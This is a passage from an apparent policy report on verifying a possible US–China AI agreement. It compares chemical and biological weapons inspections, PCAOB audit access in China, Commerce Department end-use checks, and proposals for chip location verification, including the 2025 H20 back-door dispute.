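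Panda's paper for the Federation of American Scientists examines in more detail what to inspect. Only a few materials can fuel a nuclear weapon, and physics roughly determines how much a bomb needs. The IAEA uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Computing power has no comparable threshold, because an AI system's capabilities also depend on the data, training method and model design. Private companies also make and own most AI chips, whereas weapon material has always belonged to states.

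Panda also doubts that the world would know at once when someone had built a transformative AI. Everyone learned of the atomic bomb from Hiroshima. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up the fallout, but analysts still disagreed about what it meant. An AI breakthrough might leave no such physical evidence. That would make a cut-off date hard to apply, since it is easier to date a test explosion than to establish when a model reached some level of ability. He expects that a bargain between states that have advanced AI, states that nearly have it and states that do not would be "a tall task".

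More than 60 specialists discussed these questions at the federation's round table in Washington in February 2026. They thought an agency modelled on the IAEA might not suit AI and preferred to develop norms and confidence-building measures gradually.

These criticisms apply more to copying the NPT's institutions than to borrowing its inspection methods. Panda and McKeon themselves say the comparison still helps with verification, among other areas, but add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Daley, in War on the Rocks, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes more optimistically that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

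In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks. American nuclear inspections support this argument. Johnson could promise the IAEA access to privately owned reactors because a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, already licensed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the licensing in 1975, requires reactor owners to comply with the safeguards agreement. No federal agency licenses AI data centres the way the Commission licenses reactors, so an American president who wanted to make a similar offer for AI would first need new powers over the companies that own the data centres.

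## Chemical and biological weapons: surprise inspections accepted in one treaty and refused in another

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997, gives no member special privileges like those of the five nuclear powers in the NPT. The United States and China must both admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to private chemical plants as well as military sites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published in 1994, urged the Senate to demand a new treaty, modelled on the NPT, that would let the United States keep chemical weapons and avoid intrusive inspections. The Senate approved the CWC anyway, but four years later the United States rejected biological weapons inspections that were in some ways lighter.

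### A challenge inspection, step by step

Suppose the United States suspects that a factory in China is making nerve gas. *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention entitles it to request a challenge inspection of any place in China, declared or not. It doesn't have to ask China for an explanation first, but if it does, China must give one within 10 days. The request names the site, the suspected violation and the airport where the team will land. It goes to the head of the OPCW, who picks the inspectors, and to the Executive Council, a board of 41 member governments. No American or Chinese national can be on the team. The United States may send an observer, and if China turns the observer away, the final report must record the refusal.

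The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accusing and accused countries cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so nine abstentions would let the inspection go ahead. MIRI's draft AI treaty is less strict on this point than the chemical treaty that the United States and China have already ratified, because either country could block a challenge inspection alone.

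The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
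| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours after landing | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host's alternative perimeter must enclose the whole area that the accuser asked for. If the two sides disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final, so the host can gain time by arguing but can't put any building off limits that way. Meanwhile, the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, though not employees or their cars, and can sample air, soil and waste water just outside the perimeter.

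Once inspectors are inside, the rules of managed access let the host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their residues. The host can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may also protect its national security and respect its own constitution, but it may not use either to conceal a violation.

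The chemical weapons inspection rules would need heavy rewriting for AI. The host can have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting anyone in, long enough for a large cluster to finish several prohibited training runs. An employee could leave with the model weights without being searched. A host allowed to log off its computers would hide what AI inspectors had come to see. Chemical inspectors can manage without the computers because they can test a pipe for traces of nerve agent.

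### From "open invitation" to managed access

The United States had originally asked for much more. On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush brought a draft treaty to Geneva. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he offered to open all American military and government-owned or government-controlled facilities to inspection at short notice if others did the same. He called this an "open invitation" and said his government was willing to accept the drawbacks of such openness.

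The Soviet Union objected that the inspections would burden it more than the United States, because its government owned all of its industry, whereas most American chemical plants were private. According to a Soviet account on the Marxists Internet Archive, a State Department spokesman gave no coherent answer when a journalist asked about this. In July the Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, said the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles", according to a newspaper report from the time, *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (Papers Past).

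The Soviet foreign minister then reversed Moscow's position, accepting mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal on 6 August 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*. That same month, the United States was giving up inspection anywhere under the INF Treaty. In the December speech in the CIA file, Paul Nitze said he was encouraged by the Soviet move on chemical weapons, minutes after explaining why the United States would not give Soviet inspectors the same right over missiles.

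The American retreat on chemical weapons came four years later. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that by May 1991 observers saw Washington moving towards managed access, which Britain had proposed. On 15 July the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, went further and proposed giving the inspected state the final say over the perimeter and allowing much more time before an inspection. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy, cites press reports that the Pentagon wanted to protect its stealth aircraft. Their skin contained specially treated fabric, and vapour samples taken near a factory might have revealed how to make it. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the negotiations, estimated that the proposal would reduce the treaty's verifiability to "no better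 than 10 or 15 percent". The New York Times noted that the United Nations was then pressing Iraq to open all its chemical weapons facilities.

The fear about samples had some basis. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) describes a trial in which samples collected outside a rocket-propellant plant revealed classified ingredients. In another trial, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana, an engineer from elsewhere in the company acted as a spy and deduced part of the production process by observing the plant and reading its records. A real inspector would probably have learned less, because the engineer had two and a half days with no other duties and his escorts watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team. The committee still expected some secrets to leak, at least through samples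 taken at the perimeter.

British officials were more relaxed after trial inspections at their own government's sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) reports that they concluded no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the host prepares carefully. American commentators pointed out in 1991 that the US government had not yet tried managed access at any of its most secret sites.

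The final text, completed in September 1992, falls between the two American positions. If the two sides cannot agree on a perimeter, the host's applies, much as Washington had proposed in 1991, but it must enclose everything the accuser asked to inspect. The host also keeps much of the control over what inspectors see inside. The Heritage Foundation, which was critical of the treaty, thought dropping the demand that inspectors be allowed anywhere had helped speed up the negotiations.

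China had distrusted challenge inspections throughout the negotiations. It feared that powerful states would use them to harass or spy on weaker ones, and wanted stricter control over who could demand one and why. When China signed in January 1993, it declared that members must not abuse these inspections to harm states' security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. That summer the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials search the ship in port with American experts present. They found no such cargo, and the United States refused to apologise. The incident closely matched what Chinese officials had feared, but China still ratified the CWC on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States.

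China also had a reason to join that was unrelated to the United States. The treaty obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical munitions its army left in China at the end of the Second World War.

### What the Senate and Congress attached

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. The Senate removed five others, which would have stopped the president from ratifying the treaty, before the final vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. One of the 28 forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Under another, if an inspector leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW unless the OPCW lifts the inspector's legal immunity or otherwise settles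 the matter to the company's satisfaction.

Congress added a broader protection in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty gives him no such right. A host country may protect particular secrets during an inspection, but it must admit the team. The president may also reject individual inspectors who would endanger the country's security or its "economic well-being", and under the U.S. Code no court can review his objection.

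In *Still Rudderless* (1999), Smithson argued that the president's power to refuse challenge inspections cancels the American promise to accept them. The Clinton administration's defenders called the power boilerplate against frivolous requests, or said that no president would ever use it. Smithson replied that the treaty already punishes frivolous requests, and that other countries could copy the power whether or not a president used it. Two governments had already told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the American ban on exporting samples. That ban could do the most damage, because thorough laboratory analysis may be the strongest evidence inspectors can get.

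The chemical industry had not asked for these exemptions. By Smithson's account, its trade association helped design the inspections and called the burden "reasonable and acceptable". Chemical plants were used to government inspectors, and staying outside the treaty would have hurt sales, because three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading with non-members in a category of industrial chemicals that could also be used as weapons or to make them. American companies therefore had a commercial reason to accept foreign inspectors. No proposed AI agreement yet gives American AI developers a similar reason.

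### Foreign inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant, and a treaty cannot override it. The government can invite foreign inspectors into its own arsenals, but the amendment protects the owner of a private factory from unreasonable searches by the government and any inspectors it brings.

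For routine inspections, Congress relied on the administrative warrant, which American courts already used to let safety inspectors into ordinary businesses. To get one, the government has to show only that it chose the site under a reasonable scheme. Under the 1998 law, an owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". If the owner does, the government can get a warrant by showing a judge that the plant must report to the OPCW and that the OPCW followed its own rules in selecting it. The law also caps routine inspections of the less sensitive types of plant at 20 a year nationwide.

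Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with American constitutional law. The site may be on no list, the accusation comes from a foreign government, and the inspectors are looking for evidence of something that American law treats as a crime. If the owner refuses entry, the law requires a criminal search warrant, with probable cause and an exact description of what the team will search. If China accused a private laboratory in Ohio on the word of an informant it would not identify, a judge could easily find the evidence insufficient for a warrant. The United States would then have to offer the inspectors another way to settle the question. The treaty allows for this because it requires "the greatest degree of access" that a host's constitutional duties permit.

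An AI agreement would run into the same problem at every private data centre. Congress could reduce it by requiring owners to register large data centres, which would probably make administrative warrants available for routine visits. The government would still need probable cause to search a hidden data centre, and MIRI's 24-hour deadline leaves little time to persuade a judge. Chinese companies have much weaker legal protection against searches ordered by their government. The same treaty text could therefore make Chinese companies easier to inspect than American ones, an imbalance like the one the Soviet Union complained about in 1984.

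### Routine visits and no challenges

Tucker found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and none appears to have done so since. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without requesting an inspection, although under the Senate's conditions the president is to seek one urgently when he has persuasive evidence of a serious violation. Tucker's explanations include the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused country would demand an inspection in return.

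In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. The three governments chose air strikes over a procedure they had helped to write, so a similar right to request inspections in an AI agreement might also go unused.

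Routine inspections, by contrast, have become common. By June 1999 the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants, according to Smithson. The American chemical industry was not yet taking part, because Congress had passed the necessary law 18 months late and federal agencies then argued over who would run the system. China, France, Germany and Italy threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its companies' plants. Inspections of American companies began in 2000. The United States and China have each hosted several hundred routine inspections since the treaty took effect. International inspectors also monitored the destruction of the American stockpile, which ended in 2023.

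The early inspections in the United States were tense. Smithson describes a team that arrived with the wrong plug adapter. American officials would not lend the inspectors one, and would not let them buy one at a nearby shop because it would not be approved equipment. She reports that the United States consistently received "good", the lowest of the OPCW's three grades for cooperation. Russia and South Korea later repeated the American arguments for limiting the sampling of munitions almost word for word.

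Both countries have accepted foreign inspectors in private industry for a quarter of a century, at declared sites and under agreed rules. Neither has had to decide whether to let inspectors into a secret site because a rival accused it. The United States gave its president the power to refuse such an inspection before anyone had requested one.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The United States joined in 1975 and China in 1984. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the negotiations to add verification, called it the treaty's "missing link" in *A Window of Opportunity for the BWC Ad Hoc Group* (1997). In spring 2001 he proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain production plants, and to host a limited number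 of randomly assigned visits, with two weeks' notice and access largely at the host's discretion. Suspected violations could have led to a more serious investigation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. He gave two main reasons. The inspections would not catch cheats, because equipment for growing dangerous microbes also has ordinary uses and a small weapons programme is easy to hide. They would also expose American biodefence work and companies' proprietary information. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or a way of growing it, and an inspector could take the strain away on a swab or the method in a page of notes. The American drug industry's main association opposed random visits but was more open to investigations of serious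 suspicions.

Critics, including several close American allies, replied that the draft offered the same kind of managed access Washington had accepted in the CWC, with more notice and more discretion for the host. Britain and other countries had held trial visits at drug and vaccine plants and reported that the hosts could protect their secrets. This was a strong answer on commercial secrecy, but the critics had a weaker one on detection, because a visit announced two weeks ahead would rarely surprise anyone. Supporters mostly claimed that visits would deter cheating and encourage more honest declarations, not that inspectors would find hidden weapons.

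The argument about detection does not fully explain the refusal either. The Senate approved the CWC despite recording its concern about the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance. Protecting secret biodefence work may have mattered more. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing microbes, and planned to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, and inspectors might have agreed, but the United States would have had to show it to them first.

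China supported a binding protocol in principle, but during the negotiations it sided with the states that wanted strict limits on visits and investigations. It also wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on biological exports, which the United States opposed. The United States rejected the protocol, so China did not have to say how much inspection it would accept. Since then, China has called for negotiations to resume and blamed the United States for blocking them.

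In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the group has not met since. In 2022 the convention's members set up a new working group that could discuss verification again. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not, and the convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That would be a change from 2001, although an AI system that analysed declarations and public data would not require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors.

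### Which treaty AI resembles

By the final chemical weapons negotiations, the United States had little left to protect in the weapons themselves. Bush had promised in May 1991 to give them up entirely, and American law already required the army to destroy its stockpile. Inspections still risked exposing nearby secrets, such as stealth materials, but a host can often cover those. In biodefence, inspectors would have come to examine the secret work itself, so covering it would have defeated the purpose of the visit. Chemical companies also stood to lose trade if their country stayed out of the treaty, while drug companies did not.

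AI resembles chemistry in how much equipment and material it needs. A serious chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and a large training run takes thousands of chips, so a state can list the main sites and inspectors can visit them routinely. But the work inside those sites is more like biology. The same computers serve commercial and military work, the most valuable secrets are information that a visitor could remember or copy, and both countries' armed forces are using the technology. An agreement that only counted chips at declared data centres could follow the CWC's routine inspections fairly closely. One that required inspectors to read training code or examine military models would raise the objections that ended the biological protocol, and both governments would have more to hide in AI than the United States had in biology in 2001.

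## American auditors, export officers and chip tracking in China

China admits chemical weapons inspectors under a treaty that gives every member the same duties. American officials have also asked to inspect Chinese companies under American rules, and in those cases they could withhold access to American investors or technology that the companies wanted.

### Why Beijing kept the audit files closed

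A company that sells shares on an American stock exchange must hire an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002, after a run of accounting frauds, to inspect the auditors. Its staff read the auditors' work papers, the files that record what they checked and found, and question the people who did the work. The staff do this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade they could not do it fully in China.

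Most countries reached agreements with American regulators after 2002, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) calls China an outlier. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted access to audit work papers on national security grounds. Chinese officials argued that the papers contained state secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds 'unacceptable rate' of shortcomings in mainland China audits*. This was plausible for some companies. The auditor of a state oil company, for example, might hold records of the company's reserves or its sales to the army.

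Beijing also objected on grounds of sovereignty. It insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB saw them, and on a formal agreement between the two governments' regulators. According to a 2021 PCAOB report quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China, Hong Kong determinations*, the PCAOB had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and still reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

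China cooperated in part. By April 2020 it had provided papers on 14 companies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*. It had also proposed joint inspections several times since 2019. Yi Huiman, the head of the CSRC, said in June 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving work papers to foreign regulators, as Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020) reported. Chinese law allowed companies to do this with permission, but inspectors who need the host's permission for each file see only what the host is willing to show them.

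### What the threat of delisting achieved

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in the United States in December 2020. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, to ban trading in companies' shares if a foreign government blocked the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. A year later the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking it. According to another law firm's analysis, Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022), more than 160 companies, together worth about $1.5 trillion, could have lost their listings in 2024.

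On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol. They did not publish it, and the two sides described it differently, as Hogan Lovells and Davis Polk show:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone chooses, without consulting China | The two sides communicate beforehand |
| Work papers | Complete, with nothing blacked out | Chinese regulators pass them on |
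| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors see all of it, some on a view-only basis | Special procedures apply, and work papers rarely contain state secrets |

Both accounts can be accurate, and each government could tell its public that it had upheld its principle. The United States got the right to choose what to inspect and to read all of it, while China kept its officials present and its regulators as intermediaries between the auditors and the American inspectors.

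The PCAOB tested the arrangement that autumn in Hong Kong, which spared Beijing from having foreign inspectors on the mainland. Yiu writes in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records* that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. According to the PCAOB (2022), more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong over a nine-week period. They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits, deliberately picking from the kinds that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They also asked for two batches of documents to take away, and Chinese officials delivered both on time.

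On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, which made future obstruction riskier for the companies. But the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that no company is at risk of a ban unless the PCAOB makes a new finding.

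The inspectors had enough access to find serious faults in seven of the eight audits. The PCAOB later fined Chinese firms. In 2023 its chair, Erica Williams, said the firms inspected in those first two years audited 99%, by market value, of the American-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors (Williams (2023), in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*).

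### What may have been missing from the files

The CSRC held Chinese companies responsible for protecting sensitive information when they dealt with their auditors. Hogan Lovells concluded that some restricted data might never reach an accounting firm or, therefore, an American inspector. The PCAOB could check that the audit files were unredacted, but it could not easily check what a company had chosen not to tell its auditor.

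Some sensitive companies withdrew from the New York Stock Exchange. Five large state-owned ones, including PetroChina and China Life, announced their withdrawal two weeks before the agreement, and two state airlines followed. These withdrawals may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, but the PCAOB selected audits of other state-owned companies for inspection that autumn, which suggests that the agreement still had substance.

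Critics in Congress were still unconvinced in July 2025, when Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott complained in a letter that the deal let the Chinese government control access and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). He told senators that this would be "one of the main issues" for the board (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026).

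The inspections have continued despite these doubts, and they now take place on the mainland too. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing. By then the arrangement had survived four years of disputes over tariffs, chips and Taiwan. That is a good record on the fourth degree of acceptance, which means continuing when relations sour, and the threat of delisting is a likely reason for it.

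### The laws an AI inspector would meet

Several Chinese laws would apply if a foreign inspector visited an AI company in Hangzhou and asked for the logs of a training run, a sample of the training data and an interview with an engineer.

The securities law that hampered the PCAOB would matter least to an AI inspector, who would be asking about computers. Since March 2020 it has barred foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and anyone from sending documents about securities business out of China without official consent. The Data Security Law of 2021 is broader and more relevant. It forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. The Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, has a similar rule for personal information, which training data nearly always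 contains.

China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, is broader. It covers secrets about the economy, science and technology as well as defence, and it also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. Individuals also risk criminal prosecution under the Counter-Espionage Law, which a 2023 revision extended from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security or interests. The law does not define those interests precisely. Under these laws, the engineer in Hangzhou could not be sure in advance which answers were safe.

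Most of these laws require permission rather than impose an absolute ban. A Chinese government that wanted an AI agreement could therefore grant permission in advance, much as the CSRC did for the audit files. If it did not want one, it could refuse without breaking off talks by claiming that the same laws left it no choice. An agreement would probably have to name the Chinese agency that gives permission, set a deadline for its decision and rule out prosecuting staff who cooperate.

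Passing the material through that agency would be riskier in AI than in accounting. Work papers describe a financial year that has already ended, and other records, such as bank statements, can expose a forged page. An agency that held a data centre's logs for a week could remove the entries for a secret training run, and inspectors might have nothing to compare the logs with. They would need to copy the logs at the site or have some other proof that nobody had changed them.

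### Export officers and the 60-day deadline

US Commerce Department officers do work closer to an AI inspector's, because they visit the buyer's premises. For American goods with both civilian and military uses, such as chip-making equipment and advanced machine tools, they can check before a sale that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards that the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

In April 2004 the department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on a procedure for these end-use checks. The ministry arranges each visit, and its officials go along. This answered China's objection on sovereignty, but it also let the ministry postpone checks instead of refusing them. By autumn 2022 American officials were complaining that they had been unable to carry out checks in China for about two years. The pandemic explained part of the delay, since China had closed its borders to most visitors.

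On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping limits on chip exports to China, the Commerce Department also set penalties for companies whose governments delayed its checks. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the company on its Unverified List, which means more paperwork and fewer exemptions for anyone exporting American goods to it. If the delay lasted another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell most American goods to companies on that list, and the department usually refuses one. On 7 October the department also put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List.

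The ministry soon began arranging visits. In December the department took about 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after satisfactory checks. It removed 27 more in August 2023, days before the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, went to Beijing. The deadline worked partly because Chinese companies bore the penalty for the ministry's delay, which gave them a reason to press their government to let the Americans in.

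The same rule did not work in Russia. In December 2022 the department moved nine Russian organisations from the Unverified List to the Entity List because it could not check them. The United States had already cut Russia off from most advanced American technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little to lose by refusing checks. China could also have little to lose if the United States stops selling it AI chips, or if Chinese factories can make enough of their own to replace American ones.

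These checks can be of limited use even when the host country allows them. The ministry knows about each visit in advance, and the officers can visit only a small share of buyers. A check on AI chips can also go out of date sooner than a check on a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, because a few people can unplug a rack of chips and load it onto a lorry. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting AI servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that the three had set out dummy servers elsewhere in Asia to deceive people who came to check on the real ones.

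### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would replace some of these visits with an exchange of messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored on it, then sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply took limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

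d = 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres

from the server. Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, close to a server in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds would put the chip within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip can pretend to be farther away than it is but not closer. The main weakness is the key. Anyone who extracted it could let a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

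Chip tracking is much less intrusive than the other measures that AI agreements would need. It doesn't require anyone to enter a building, and it can reveal the country or region where a chip is, but not what the chip is computing or for whom.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and a group of representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. Sellers would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The department would also have to study further security features. This provision probably alarmed Chinese readers most, because American researchers had discussed chips that could restrict their own use.

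### The summons over the H20

The H20 was a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could be sold legally in China. The American government stopped the sales in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to let them resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain, with supporting documents, the risk of back doors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into a chip or control it. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and American experts who had said that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

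Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. In a longer statement on 5 August, also meant for Congress, its head of security, David Reber, added that the chips had no "kill switches" for remote shutdown either. He argued that they should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments would find them. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it and the public objected.

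Chinese regulators have published no evidence of a back door in the H20, but their suspicion was not absurd. That August, the press reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Nvidia could not easily prove that the chip contained nothing hidden, because it would have had to let Chinese experts study the design and the software that controls the chip, which are among its most valuable secrets. The Chinese summons was therefore a request to inspect an American company's technology, and a full answer would have raised the same commercial objection that Chinese companies raise.

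Security was probably not the only motive. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV complained that the H20 was neither safe, advanced nor good for the environment. Only the first complaint relates to back doors. When Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, they also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei.

Both governments have used chips as a bargaining tool, and their positions on sales continued to shift. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on these sales in January 2026. Chinese officials at first held up purchases and then approved some. Also in December, Nvidia introduced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. The software might help honest owners find stolen chips,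 but smugglers would not install it.

### Why pressure opened files and factories but not chips

The simplest explanation is that China had more to lose by refusing American auditors and export officers than by refusing the H20. More than 160 Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings, and dozens more could have lost American suppliers. The H20 mattered less because it was a weakened product and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. American pressure is therefore likely to be strongest where China has no substitute for what it would lose. The H200 is harder to replace than the H20, which may be why Chinese officials approved some purchases of it.

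American visitors have got less access when they could neither apply pressure nor offer a reward. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (July 2026), a commentary on the state-run website China Economic Net, described a visit to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou by a commission that advises Congress on China. The commission had recommended tighter export controls the year before. It failed to get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies, and it had nothing to offer them.

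China's control over the inspections also mattered. Chinese regulators handed over the audit files and sat in on the interviews. The Ministry of Commerce arranged the factory visits and could see where the officers went. A chip that reported its position to an American server would give no Chinese official a similar role. It would also keep reporting for as long as it was in use, whereas auditors and export officers leave when they finish. A location check reveals less than an audit, but it could look worse to a security official because he cannot watch it happen or be sure that it does nothing else.

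The measures also came about differently. American law created the pressure for audits and export checks, but the two governments negotiated the procedures. This allowed the CSRC, in remarks published by Mondo Visione, to call the outcome a "practical path for cooperation" that respected both countries' laws. The Chip Security Act offered China no such agreement. Congress was writing rules for American exporters, and Chinese buyers would have had to accept the chips as sold.

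China accepted both the audit inspections and the export checks, although it could inspect little in the United States in return. The audit agreement is equal on paper. CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) cites the CSRC as saying that each side can inspect the relevant firms in the other country. But China has little use for this right because American companies rarely list on Chinese exchanges. The checks on exports to China were also one-sided. Access to markets and technology could therefore take the place of reciprocity when the information at stake was narrow.

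The wording about equality still had some value because it let Chinese officials deny that they had submitted to a foreign regulator. Nobody offered to let China verify the location of some American chips. Such an offer would have given Chinese officials something they could defend at home, although it would not have been an equal exchange either, since Washington already publishes far more about its data centres than Beijing does.

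China has created a similar system. Under dual-use export rules that took effect in December 2024, its Ministry of Commerce can check how foreign buyers use controlled Chinese goods, and can put buyers that do not cooperate on a watch list much like the American Unverified List. American manufacturers depend on some of these goods, including certain rare-earth metals. If Chinese officials ask to see how an American defence supplier uses them, the US government will have to decide whether to allow the kind of visit it has demanded from China since 2004.

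## Exemptions for military and intelligence AI in international agreements

Most international agreements on AI exclude military and intelligence work. They therefore do not test how much military work the United States is willing to show, as a Chinese request to visit an American defence supplier would. A few other agreements address military AI, but none provides for inspectors.

### The European texts

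The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States is not a member, but it helped negotiate the convention and signed it that day. The United States has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations.

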